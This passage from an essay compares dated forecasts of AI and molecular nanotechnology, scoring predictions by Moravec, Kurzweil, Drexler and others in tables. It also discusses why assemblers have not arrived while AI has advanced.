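A later call, with a deadline of 31 October 2026, is more favorable to nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute now groups "automated nanotechnology" with brain emulation and frontier biology as work that a good transition to AI would make possible. Grants typically run from $30,000 to $100,000, and the smaller ones go to other subjects, such as AI insurance. But the institute judges applications partly by whether they can produce results within one to three years and before artificial general intelligence arrives. That suits computer simulation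 much better than a long attempt to build a new kind of machine. A grant of $100,000 is also very small compared with Jones's estimate of $150 million for expanding research on molecular machines.

Foresight still supports nanotechnology, which it was founded to promote, but AI now determines most of its programme. Its staff could reasonably say that AI is the powerful technology that arrived, and that preparing for such technologies was always the institute's purpose.

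### Forecasts of AI

The early writers left enough dated forecasts to compare the two technologies. Forecasts of computing power were the most accurate. In his 1988 book, Moravec estimated that the brain performs 10^13 operations a second. He expected a $10 million computer to match that before 2010 and a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that computers would overtake the brain by about 2020, in a passage quoted in *future history*, an online collection of old predictions.

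| Forecast | What it predicted | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not before 2001 | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 operations a second for $10 million before 2010 and for $1,000 by 2030 | Both early, in 2003 and about 2020 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and not before 2005 or after 2030 | Missed 2023, but 2030 is still possible |
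| Moravec, 1999 | Robots with human abilities by about 2040 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Computers overtake the brain's computing power by about 2020 | The largest passed his figure by 2013 |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | Self-improving AI in about 2020 | Missed, though AI now helps to develop AI |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045 | Undecided |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | The same two dates | Undecided |

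Whether Kurzweil's 2029 date proves right will depend on what counts as human-level. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. Kurzweil's bet requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. A program that passed them might still fall short of Epoch's standard for its employees.

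### Forecasts of nanotechnology

Many forecasts put the arrival of molecular nanotechnology at about 2015. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a later essay, reports that in 1986 Drexler expected assemblers within thirty years. In a 1993 item for *Wired*, archived in Elon University's database of predictions, he wrote that trends pointed to molecular-sized devices by around 2015, and that "a million modern supercomputers could fit in your pocket". He gave 2015 again when *Wired* asked a panel of experts in 1995. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology thought molecular manufacturing "likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020", according to IEET's *Predicting the Future*.

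| Forecast | What it predicted | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler, 1986, as later recalled | Assemblers by about 2016 | Wrong |
| Drexler, 1993 | Computing devices of molecular size around 2015 | Wrong |
| Drexler, 1995 | An assembler in 2015 | Wrong |
| Christine Peterson, 1998 | Nanotechnology around 2015 | Wrong |
| Yudkowsky, 2000 | 95 percent chance of arrival between 2002 and 2020 | Wrong |
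| Joy, 2000 | Assemblers quite likely within 20 years | Wrong |
| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | Almost certain by 2020 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Factories based on nanotechnology in the 2020s | No prototype |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Tiny robots linking brains to computers in the 2030s | Undecided, with no prototype |

Drexler's pocket supercomputers show how far off the forecast was. The fastest computer of 1993 did about 6 × 10^10 calculations a second, so a million of them would do 6 × 10^16. The fastest computer of 2015 did little more than half that, filled a hall and drew about 18 megawatts.

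Seven wrong forecasts are less damning than they look because they were not independent. The forecasters read one another, and several reasoned from the same trend. In another passage from *future history*, Peterson openly used Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, to "project a credible date of arrival". Moravec used much the same trend to forecast AI. His forecast did far better because AI, unlike an assembler, depends directly on the chips whose progress he was projecting.

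The forecasters' confidence is harder to excuse. Someone who says 95 percent, or "almost certainly", should be wrong about one time in twenty, and neither estimate included the steps that would lead to the machine.

*Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* attributes the delay in nanotechnology to politics. It argues that Drexler assumed some government could still run a project like the one that built the atomic bomb, although the United States had lost that ability by the 1970s. Readers who replied mostly thought the science was harder than Drexler had expected. One added that nanotechnology lacked profitable intermediate steps like those that now fund AI research. This is the best of these explanations because it accounts for the difference between the two fields. Companies could sell a program that recognised speech badly and use the money to build a better one, but nobody has found a customer for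 a partially built assembler.

Assemblers may still arrive despite the failed dates, since forecasts about AI also failed for a long time. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and he was badly wrong. But AI researchers in 1985 had working programs to improve and faster computers every year, while nobody yet has even a crude assembler. Drug companies now pay for protein design because they want new binders and enzymes, but they have much less reason to pay for the programmable machines that would come next on Drexler's path.
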